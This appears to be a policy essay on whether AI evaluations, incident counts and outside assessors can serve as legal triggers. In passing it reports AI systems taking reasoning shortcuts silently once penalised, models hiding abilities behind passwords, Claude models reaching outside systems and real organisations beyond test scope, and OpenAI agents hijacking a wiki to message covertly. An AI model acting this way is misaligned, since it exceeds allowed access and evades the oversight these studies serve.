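According to the safety report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's answers rose by 26 percent during the run. If 100 shortcuts at the start became 126, the number taken silently rose from about 11 to 46. A regulator who counted how often the model discussed shortcuts would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in discussion. The figures come from a small run that Google did not use for any released model, so they may not hold elsewhere.

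A law that penalised developers for suspicious statements in a model's reasoning would encourage them to train models not to make such statements, and testers would lose one of their best sources of evidence. Google says it does not penalise its models for what they write in their reasoning. Legislators could require other developers to do the same, and let investigators read the reasoning without scoring it or fining developers for it.

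More realistic tests would also help, but they carry risks. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access while testing its hacking ability. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer allows internet access by default. Removing access makes a test safer for outsiders, but it also makes it easier for a model to recognise that it is being tested.

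### Weak effort, missing tests and familiar questions

Elicitation is testers' effort to get a model to perform as well as it can. Suppose a model solves a dangerous task in 3 percent of attempts. A tester who tries once will probably report a failure, while one who tries 100 times has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success. Giving the model tools and better instructions also affects the result. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) found that most of the techniques it surveyed improved test results at least as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would.

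If a high score brings expensive duties, a developer has little reason to try hard to draw out a model's abilities during testing. Legislators can set a minimum for that effort, such as the number of attempts, budget and tools that a capable attacker could use, but they would have to update it often. They could also require developers to train the model further on the tested task. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then often recovered the ability by training the models on a few good examples. This result is encouraging, but the method might work less well on a model that actively resisted training.

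A company may also avoid an unwelcome result by not testing, or by deciding that a model doesn't need a report. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without safety documentation it had promised governments, although the company said it had tested the model. The same spring, according to Fortune, OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", while advertising it as more capable than GPT-4o. Both cases show that what gets reported depends heavily on who decides whether a test or report is due, though neither shows a company avoiding tests because of a law.

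A law can remove developers' incentive to avoid testing by treating an untested model as dangerous until adequate tests show otherwise, much as the early draft of SB 1047 did. A compute threshold can exempt most small models from this rule.

Developers can also train a model, deliberately or not, on the questions testers will ask. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that about 34 percent of the tasks in one METR collection have public solutions, which are almost certainly in the training data of leading models. This probably makes a model look more dangerous than it is on a capability test. On a safeguard test, it makes the model look safer than it is, because the model can learn to refuse the published requests but still answer rephrased versions.

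Testers can keep their questions secret and replace them regularly. But other researchers can't check a secret test for mistakes, and a developer that fails it can't tell whether the result was fair. Publishing each set of questions after its last use would help with both problems, though testers would have to keep writing new ones.

### Counting incidents without encouraging silence

The number of incidents a company finds depends on how hard it looks. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, records of what its models had done, and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case. Staff found these transcripts while preparing material for METR, then searched about 481 million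 transcripts and found no other case as serious.

The first search gives a rate of 1 in 47,000. The last gives 1 in 120 million, about 2,500 times lower, mainly because most of the extra transcripts came from settings where such a break-in was far less likely. To compare companies, a regulator would have to count opportunities for the same kind of failure. The four incidents are also weak evidence about how often unrelated failures occur, because they shared a cause. One outside partner had built all the tests and mistakenly left them connected to the internet.

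Fewer small incidents do not necessarily mean a lower risk of catastrophe. BP relied on low personal injury rates as a sign of safety before the 2005 explosion that killed 15 workers at its Texas City refinery. An independent panel led by James Baker later found that those rates were a poor indicator of the risk of a major fire or explosion. An AI developer could likewise reduce harmless break-ins while its defences against a serious attack got worse.

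Companies may also fail to disclose incidents they know about. Moody (2026) wrote that OpenAI agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages, and that OpenAI seemed to have known many months before the public did. Nobody outside the company can say how many similar cases it has not disclosed.

Suppose that disclosing a break-in would cost a company $20 million in lost contracts, and that if the company said nothing, there would be a 30 percent chance of someone else exposing it. By staying silent, the company would expect to lose $6 million plus 30 percent of any fine for concealment. That fine would have to exceed about $47 million for disclosure to be cheaper. California's maximum fine of $1 million would hardly affect the decision.

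Protected reporting instead reduces the cost of being honest. If a confidential report cost the company only $2 million, reporting would be cheaper than silence even without a fine. American aviation has a similar system, in which NASA has collected pilots' reports of their mistakes since 1976 and removed their names. NASA has no power to punish pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration, which does, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

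When incident reports are confidential, customers and researchers learn less. One compromise is to give regulators the full report immediately and publish the technical facts later. Regulators could also reserve large fines for developers that conceal incidents or fail to look for them. In July 2026, METR proposed that independent researchers investigate serious incidents. It described the questions they should answer and the access they might need.

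### Independent testers and what they can see

An outside tester may still depend on the company whose model it tests. In September METR (2026) summarised its assessment of how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 can do AI research. METR was not paid for the work and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. It had 10 business days to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

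Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's view of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe in July. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples in the private version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

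This review is a serious objection to using company risk estimates as a legal trigger. If limited capability is the main reason for a low estimate, that reason weakens as models improve. And a regulator can't use a method that might miss a rise in risk to determine when a duty should begin. But Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's private report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic requested no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

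Giving evaluators more access to a company's data does not necessarily bring agreement. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic provided extensive private data but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. Much of it also had several plausible interpretations. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but they thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, so a legal duty tied to that threshold would have been in dispute from the start.

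Dario Amodei pledged in September to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, and compared them to the officials who supervise banks from inside. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to AI companies and depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw. That dependence weakens the comparison with banks, because a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor. A law could give evaluators a right of access, fund them through a fee on all developers and let them publish adverse findings.

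A usable measure would also require settling how much evaluators may reveal. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring this risk. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can judge both the companies and the evaluators. Some of that evidence would help rivals or attackers, so an official body might have to decide what to withhold.

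The timing of assessments also matters. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that the August report described the situation a month earlier, which is a long time at the current pace. In June, METR (2026) argued that periodic assessments of a whole company are more promising for misalignment than a single check when a model goes on sale. They can cover models that staff use internally before release, though a new model could still appear between assessments.

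### What is in force and what would make a measure ready

The EU AI Act requires evaluations that use standardised, state-of-the-art methods. Europe's voluntary Code of Practice adds standards for eliciting a model's capabilities, precautions against deliberate underperformance and, in most cases, independent outside evaluators. California's SB 53 does not require outside evaluators. It exempts incident reports from public records requests, but from 2027 the state must publish an anonymous annual summary of them. Neither law sets a numerical limit on capability, incidents or estimated risk. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53 partly as a way to gather the evidence that later rules will need.

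Regulators could test a measure before any duty depends on it. They could have two independent teams assess the same 20 models and check whether both teams place the same ones above a proposed threshold. They could also include models with abilities that researchers had deliberately hidden. If the teams found all 60 of 60 hidden abilities, the rule of three would put their miss rate below 5 percent with about 95 percent confidence, at least for abilities hidden in similar ways.

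They could then check whether the scores predicted what models do outside the test. If so, models that did badly on a safeguard test would give more prohibited help after release, and models that did well on a hacking test would be better at finding flaws in real software. Surprise tests should also give similar results to scheduled ones. These findings would have to hold once money depended on the scores, so the regulator would need to keep repeating the checks after the measure became law.

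Narrow tests of a model's hacking ability and its resistance to known attacks could meet these conditions soonest, because testers can run them often and compare the results with what happens in use. A single number for the risk of catastrophe would be much harder to validate, because there is no record of catastrophes to compare it with.
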